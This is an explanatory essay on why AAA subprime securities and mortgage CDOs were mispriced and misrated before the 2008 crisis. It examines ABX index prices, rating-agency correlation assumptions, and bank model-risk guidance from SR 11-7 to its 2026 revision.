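AAA prices gave little warning before the summer of 2007, but later fell so far that defaults could hardly explain them. *The Bear's Lair* (Stanton and Wallace, 2011) found that prices of the AAA ABX indexes during the crisis were inconsistent with any reasonable assumption about mortgage defaults, and that price changes were only weakly related to the performance of the underlying loans.

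As Collin-Dufresne summarized an early version of their calculation, the prices implied that more than half of the loans would default and that lenders would recover less than 10 percent of the money. If half of a pool defaults and lenders recover 10 percent, the pool loses 45 percent. In the New Century deal, this would have cost the AAA tranches about 31 percent of their value:

(45 − 20.65) ÷ 79.35 = 31 percent.

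A recovery rate that low would mean foreclosed houses were almost worthless. The loss is also more than 40 times the 0.7 percent that subprime AAA bonds from those years had suffered by the end of 2013. The comparison is inexact because the index tracked the AAA tranches that were last in line for repayment, which made them riskier than the average AAA tranche.

Collin-Dufresne was not convinced that investors had simply mispriced the subprime bonds. One of his objections was to Stanton and Wallace's assumption that borrowers would pay off 25 percent of the loans each year, as they had in the past. At that rate, 58 percent of the loans would be paid off after three years and could no longer default, so the rest would have to perform extremely badly to justify the prices. But by then few subprime borrowers could refinance, and Collin-Dufresne thought a repayment rate near zero was more realistic.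 That would leave more loans in the pool that could default, making a large loss more plausible.

His broader objection was that prices don't simply forecast losses, because investors who fear a crash will pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, especially while the crash seems to be happening. This affected AAA debt of every kind. According to Collin-Dufresne and colleagues, the yearly cost of insuring the safest bonds backed by commercial mortgages rose from 0.02 to 7 percentage points, and the cost for the safest CDX tranche rose from 0.05 to 1 point. So whatever drove down the AAA subprime indexes was not limited to subprime loans.

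Investors who thought AAA prices were too low often lacked the cash to buy. Collin-Dufresne illustrates the shortage with a trade in company bonds. During the crisis, an investor could buy a bond together with insurance against its default and still earn about 2 percentage points more than the cost of a bank loan on investment-grade bonds, and 7 points more on junk bonds. In theory this was a riskless profit, but lenders demanded that the buyer put up a growing share of the price, from 5 percent in June 2007 to between 20 and 25 percent in February 2009. An investor with $10 million could therefore hold $200 million of bonds at the start but only $40 million to $50 million by the end. Investors who still had money could choose among many bargains, and they were unlikely to choose the AAA ABX first because it was probably one of the riskiest.

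This helps explain the low prices, but it also supports Stanton and Wallace's practical conclusion. Many financial firms used the ABX to value their subprime holdings. If the index reflected a shortage of cash and a fear of catastrophe as well as expected defaults, a firm that used it could report heavy losses on bonds whose borrowers were mostly still paying. A firm with contracts like AIG's then had to hand over collateral based on such prices, whether or not the losses ever came.

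## What lessons about trusting models have been drawn, and do they hold?

Since the crash, modellers, academics and bank supervisors have drawn much the same lessons about when to trust a model. Most of these lessons are sound, and applying them before 2007 could have shown that the AAA ratings of mortgage CDOs were far too generous. They would have helped less with ordinary mortgage securities, because those ratings depended on a judgement about house prices that checking a model cannot provide.

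### The supervisors' guidance of 2011

The most detailed set of checks is in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's cover letter. The supervisors did not mention mortgage securities, but wrote that they were drawing on the experience of the previous several years.

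They defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, even if some inputs are expert opinions. Model risk is the danger that people will make harmful decisions because a model contains errors or because they use a sound model for something it was not designed to do. The rating agencies had both problems. S&P's LEVELS model underestimated the risk of some loans, and CDO analysts applied methods developed for company debt to mortgage bonds.

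The Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to validate their models in three ways:

- **Conceptual soundness:** Reviewers examine the theory, data and assumptions, and change the inputs to see how far the results move.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** They check whether products, customers or markets have changed since the model was built, compare its results with those of other models, and track how often staff override it.
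- **Outcomes analysis:** They compare forecasts with what happened. In back-testing, they use a period that the developers did not use to build the model, over the same horizon as the forecast.

Back-testing a ten-year default forecast takes ten years, so the supervisors also recommended early-warning measures that start soon after a model goes into use.

People with no stake in whether a model passes should generally validate it, and banks should review every model at least once a year. The guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people. They need an incentive to find faults, the competence to recognize them, and enough influence to get the model changed.

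The check on overrides would have been useful at S&P, whose committees regularly allowed more AAA debt than its CDO model did. The supervisors regarded frequent overrides as a sign that a model may need revision, but at S&P the overrides themselves needed investigating, because CDOs with larger ones tended to suffer worse downgrades later. The guidance applied to banks, not to rating agencies. Its closest equivalent for ratings was a requirement that banks validate models they bought from outside vendors.

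### Checking the inputs

The supervisors wanted banks to rigorously assess whether their data were accurate and suited to the model. For mortgage ratings, this would have meant checking the loan records. Those checks would have helped, but false records probably explain only 5 to 25 percent of defaults or losses. The supervisors also warned that a credit model can become unreliable when lenders change their standards. Even accurate records may not reveal such a change.

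The most important input to a mortgage CDO's rating was the rating of each bond in it, which came from another model. In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2011) drew on interviews with 77 people in the market to study how the agencies handled this. All three agencies had one group for mortgage bonds and another for CDOs, and the CDO group analysed a mortgage CDO much like one made of company debt.

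MacKenzie argues that this procedure often counted the benefit of diversification twice. The mortgage group gave a deal credit for spreading its risk over thousands of borrowers in different places, and the CDO group then gave credit for spreading money over many such deals. The second credit makes sense for company bonds, because pooling them can average out the problems particular to each company. But pooling the loans behind a mortgage bond has already averaged out most of that kind of risk.

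An auditor who only confirmed that the CDO group had copied every BBB rating correctly would have found nothing wrong.

### Data from good years

The supervisors called validation especially important in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic and the data may not reflect a crisis. At least one rating agency had recognized this problem before the crash. Brigo and colleagues quote an April 2007 report in which Fitch wrote that the previous ten years "by no means marked a high investment grade stress" of the kind a AAA or AA rating should withstand. Fitch was writing about a product based on company debt, but mortgages had been under even less stress during those ten years.

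Data from good years can make a lenient assumption look strict. In November 2001 S&P's CDO model set the correlation between bonds of the same type at 0.3. According to an S&P source, the data on mortgage bonds and similar securities were too limited for a reliable estimate, and S&P chose 0.3 partly for consistency with the figure for companies in the same industry. In a 2004 paper that MacKenzie cites, Parisi found that losses on pairs of American mortgage pools had an average correlation of only 0.06 from 1995 to 2002. The two numbers measure different things, but 0.3 would have looked strict by comparison. MacKenzie found nobody who clearly foresaw at the time how lenient it would turn out to be.

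A common response to limited data is to add a safety margin. The Federal Reserve and OCC pointed out that an extreme point on a model's distribution may not be conservative if the distribution is wrong. The same concern applies to Moody's practice of more than doubling the worst loss in its simulation.

In *WARNING* (2010), Andrew Lo, an MIT economist who also worked for an investment firm, and Mark Mueller, also at MIT, explain why more data sometimes fail to help. They argue that when quantitative models in economics fail, it is almost always because people used methods meant for one kind of uncertainty to manage another. They start from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which probabilities fully describe, and uncertainty, which they do not, and divide the range between the two into levels. The table applies these levels to mortgages.

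| Level | Kind of uncertainty | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete certainty | The monthly payment due on a fixed-rate loan |
| 2 | Risk with known odds | The default rate in an invented pool whose odds are given |
| 3 | Fully reducible: enough data would reveal the odds | How defaults vary with credit scores in a stable economy |
| 4 | Partially reducible: some of it can never be quantified | How likely a national fall in house prices is |
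| 5 | Irreducible: no probability can describe it | How a government will respond to a crisis it has never faced |

S&P's unused records of 2.8 million loans would have helped with the third level but hardly at all with the fourth.

The scale is easier to apply after a disaster than before one. An analyst in 2005, impressed by 60 years without a national fall in house prices, might have put the risk of one at level 3 and considered the matter settled. Lo and Mueller propose a checklist for applying their scale, but whoever fills it in still has to recognize what the data cannot show.

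### Showing how the answer changes

In January 2009 two prominent specialists in quantitative finance, Derman and Wilmott (2009), published *The Financial Modelers' Manifesto*. They complained that CDO models reduced everything unknown about defaults to a single correlation, and proposed an oath in which modellers promise not to give users "false comfort" about a model's accuracy and to state its assumptions and oversights. The rating agencies' CDO analysts usually did not look at the mortgages at all, so the manifesto was too generous to the agencies when it described CDO models as applying probability theory to thousands of mortgages.

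The supervisors similarly suggested that reports to decision makers give a range of results under different assumptions, because a single number can look more precise than it is.

A buyer of AAA securities in mid-2006 could have made such a table from published information. The table below combines Lehman's 2005 loss forecasts with the structure of the New Century deal. It assumes that excess spread absorbs the first four percentage points of loss, that a CDO holds only BBB tranches like New Century's, and that the CDO's AAA tranches have 25 percent credit support. The second row is halfway between two of Lehman's forecasts, and the last two rows extend them in a straight line.

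| House prices | Loss on the mortgage pool | Loss on BBB tranches | Loss on the CDO's AAA tranches | Loss on the mortgage deal's AAA tranches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise 5% a year | 5.6% | None | None | None |
| Rise 2.5% a year | 8.35% | 36% | 15% | None |
| Flat for three years | 11.1% | 100% | 100% | None |
| Fall 14% over three years | 17.1% | 100% | 100% | None |
| Fall 30% | 24% | 100% | 100% | None |
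| Fall 40% | 28% | 100% | 100% | 4% |

The two AAA ratings covered different levels of risk. The CDO's AAA tranches would begin to lose money if house prices rose by less than about 3 percent a year, while those of the mortgage deal could withstand a fall of almost a third. The mortgage deal's result depends heavily on excess spread. Without it, the deal's AAA tranches would begin to lose money after a fall of about 23 percent.

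The buyer would also have needed the probability of each row to decide whether either security deserved its rating. Fitch's standard for AAA was a 0.19 percent chance of default within ten years, or about one in 500. A rough estimate would have been enough to judge the CDO, because Lehman's fairly optimistic analysts put the chance of flat or falling prices at 20 percent, about a hundred times Fitch's standard.

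The buyer of the mortgage deal had to judge whether the chance of house prices falling by about a third was more or less than one in 500. A buyer who estimated one in 1,000 would have agreed with the AAA rating, while a buyer who estimated one in 50 would have rated the bond slightly below A. The table cannot show which estimate was right, and there had been too few national housing crashes to tell.

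The table also shows only final losses, not the earlier fall in market prices that drained AIG of cash.

### Products built to fit the model

Publishing a model's assumptions helps investors judge it, but it also helps bankers design deals that exploit its weaknesses. MacKenzie found that bankers designed CDOs with the rating methods in mind. In June 2006 a source told him the whole CDO market was "rating-agency-driven at some level". Bankers wanted to create highly rated tranches that paid more than other securities with the same rating, because ratings limited what many investors could buy.

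S&P's correlation of 0.3 between bonds of the same type shows how much could depend on one assumption. When S&P chose it, subprime bonds typically made up only 30 to 40 percent of the pool in a CDO of asset-backed securities, so the correlation between different types of bonds, which S&P set at 0.1, mattered at least as much. Bankers then built CDOs almost entirely from mortgage bonds, so nearly all of the modeled correlation depended on the 0.3. One of MacKenzie's sources said that a figure of 0.5 would have made CDOs of lower-rated mortgage bonds unprofitable.

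Vasicek's formula gives similar results. The table shows how much credit support a AAA tranche would need to meet Fitch's standard if the CDO held a very large pool of BBB bonds, each with a 3.74 percent chance of default.

| Correlation | Support needed if defaulted bonds recover half their value | Support needed if they recover nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 96% |

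At 0.3, the 25 percent support that such CDOs actually had looks more than adequate if defaulted bonds recover half their value. At 0.5, it is too low, and the banker has to sell more of the deal as lower-rated tranches, which cost more in interest.

Derman and Wilmott argued that no model stays right because "the world changes in response to the ones we use". Keeping models secret would be a poor solution, since it would also stop outsiders from finding the errors. The supervisors recommended checking regularly whether a model still suited the products people used it for. At S&P, such a check could have given a warning when subprime bonds came to dominate CDOs, but it would have helped only if someone had then questioned the assumed correlation of 0.3.

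### One method for the whole market

The supervisors told banks to consider the combined risk of all their models, because several can fail together if they share data, assumptions or methods. Before 2007, this danger extended far beyond any one bank. MacKenzie cites a 2007 paper by Cantor, ap Gwilym and Thomas, which counted more than 100 American federal laws and 50 regulations that used credit ratings. Of the American fund managers they surveyed, 74 percent had to buy securities with at least a minimum rating.

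The usual remedy is to compare models, but the agencies already had different ones. Fitch assumed a correlation of about 0.55 between subprime bonds and S&P assumed 0.3, but Fitch's assumption may have been no stricter in practice. Its model ran one year at a time, and a bond that survived the first year began the second unaffected by it. Because a bad economy did not carry over from year to year, Fitch needed a higher correlation to produce as many disasters.

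Even a stricter model would not have protected investors if banks could hire a different agency. Fitch's share of CDO ratings fell from around 65 percent before 2004 to around 15 percent in 2006 and 2007, while S&P and Moody's each rated between 85 and 95 percent of CDOs. Fitch may have lost business for other reasons, but banks had little need to hire the strictest agency.

Banks also found it hard to change models. Brigo and colleagues explain that some alternatives to the Gaussian copula matched market prices better but treated the losses of a pool as a single quantity, so traders could not use them to work out how to hedge against one company's default. A bank that adopted a new model also had to rebuild the computer systems connected to it. So banks kept a method whose standard version could produce negative losses, as if companies had come back from default.

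Using several models gives little protection if they share a mistaken forecast. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that agreement between a model and its benchmark can give a bank "a false degree of comfort". In 2006, a bank could have compared three agencies' ratings and found them nearly identical, but this would have shown only that the agencies were equally optimistic.

### Independent reviewers

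The supervisors wanted independent reviewers because people rarely question a model that works in their favour. At S&P, for example, the surveillance team's inputs predicted later downgrades better than those of the team that worked with the bankers.

Independence is of little use without influence, as a calculation at one rating agency shows. Around 2006, some of its CDO specialists modelled the mortgages behind the bonds, "as a case of intellectual curiosity". They chose a correlation between mortgages that fitted the bonds' existing ratings, then simulated defaults and recorded how often pairs of BBB tranches failed together. The results implied a correlation between the tranches of about 0.8, not 0.3.

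The specialists never wrote up this result. They told MacKenzie that their method was simplistic and that they were not responsible for rating mortgage CDOs at the time. They were competent to provide effective challenge but had no authority over the ratings. This account relies on their memories, but it is consistent with the mathematics of thin slices that all fail in the same crash.

MacKenzie thinks that the way rating agencies divided work between groups mattered, as well as fees. His main evidence is a comparison with CDOs made from tranches of corporate CDOs. One group at each agency handled both layers of these deals. It analysed all the underlying company debts together, so it counted diversification only once. The deals were less profitable to build, and the market for them stayed much smaller.

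The same agencies earned fees from both products, which makes it harder to blame fees alone. But the comparison is imperfect, because mortgage CDOs were also much harder to analyse this way. Analysts would have had to combine the loan records from every underlying deal and trace the payments through each one, and MacKenzie's sources still did not think this was fully practical.

An oath would have given the CDO specialists a reason to report their result, but it would not have made anyone act on it. Maurice Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, calls an oath for mathematicians "necessary, but not sufficient". Chiodo teaches a course on the subject at the University of Cambridge that includes CDOs among its case studies. The course covers the pressure employers put on mathematicians, and the highest level of ethical engagement it describes is calling out the bad mathematics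 of others. It began in 2016 and is still optional, with no exam, so it mostly reaches students who already care about the problem.

### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk, with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The FDIC had adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The three supervisors said they wanted to tailor their approach to each bank's size and risks.

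| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | All banks under the two supervisors, according to size and use of models | Mostly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on theory | Only complex ones, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed schedule |
| Status | Supervisors expected banks to follow it | Ignoring it brings no supervisory criticism |
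| Warning about data from good years | Included | Left out |

The Federal Reserve kept the main ideas, including effective challenge, outcomes analysis and the danger of shared assumptions. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. But the new text drops the detailed advice on sensitivity analysis, overrides and false conservatism. It also leaves out generative AI, although the OCC (2026) has since given examiners a separate framework for judging how banks use what it calls "Super Intelligence".

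The revision may save banks time on harmless spreadsheets, but simple calculations can cause trouble too. Moody's rated the lower tranches of mortgage deals with a short formula, and a bank using something similar today could argue that its formula is not a model. The change in status may also weaken internal reviewers, who can no longer warn managers that supervisors will criticize the bank for ignoring the guidance.

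### Would more scrutiny have changed the outcome?

If shared optimism about house prices caused the crisis, as some economists argue, better checks on models might not have helped much. A reviewer in 2005 would probably have shared the model builders' views about housing. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would have reassured the reviewer, because subprime loans made from 2002 to 2005 had performed well so far. The OCC had also published guidance on validating models in May 2000, before the boom in subprime securities, but national banks still relied on bad models.

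This argument is persuasive for AAA mortgage securities. Their safety depended on the likelihood of a very large fall in house prices, and a reviewer who thought such a fall almost impossible would have approved the ratings.

That argument is much less persuasive for CDOs. The specialists who arrived at a correlation of 0.8 started from the agencies' own ratings, so they did not need a gloomy forecast. At that correlation, a AAA tranche needs about 48 percent credit support even if defaulted bonds recover half their value, almost twice what CDOs of BBB bonds typically had. Lehman's forecasts also made the CDOs look unsafe, although its analysts thought house prices were much more likely to rise than fall.

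Stricter CDO ratings could also have affected mortgage lending, because CDOs bought about 90% of the BBB subprime bonds. MacKenzie argues that CDOs had displaced more cautious investors, who used to study the loans before buying the lower tranches. Without CDOs, lenders would probably have had to make safer loans or pay those investors more, though nobody can say how much smaller the boom would have been.

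At least one bank, Goldman Sachs, examined the mortgage bonds inside CDOs more closely. Around 2006, it began to model CDOs in a way broadly similar to the specialists' calculation, and its results seem to have been significantly more pessimistic than the usual ones. In late 2006, it decided to sell or hedge its mortgage investments. MacKenzie could not establish whether the new model influenced that decision.
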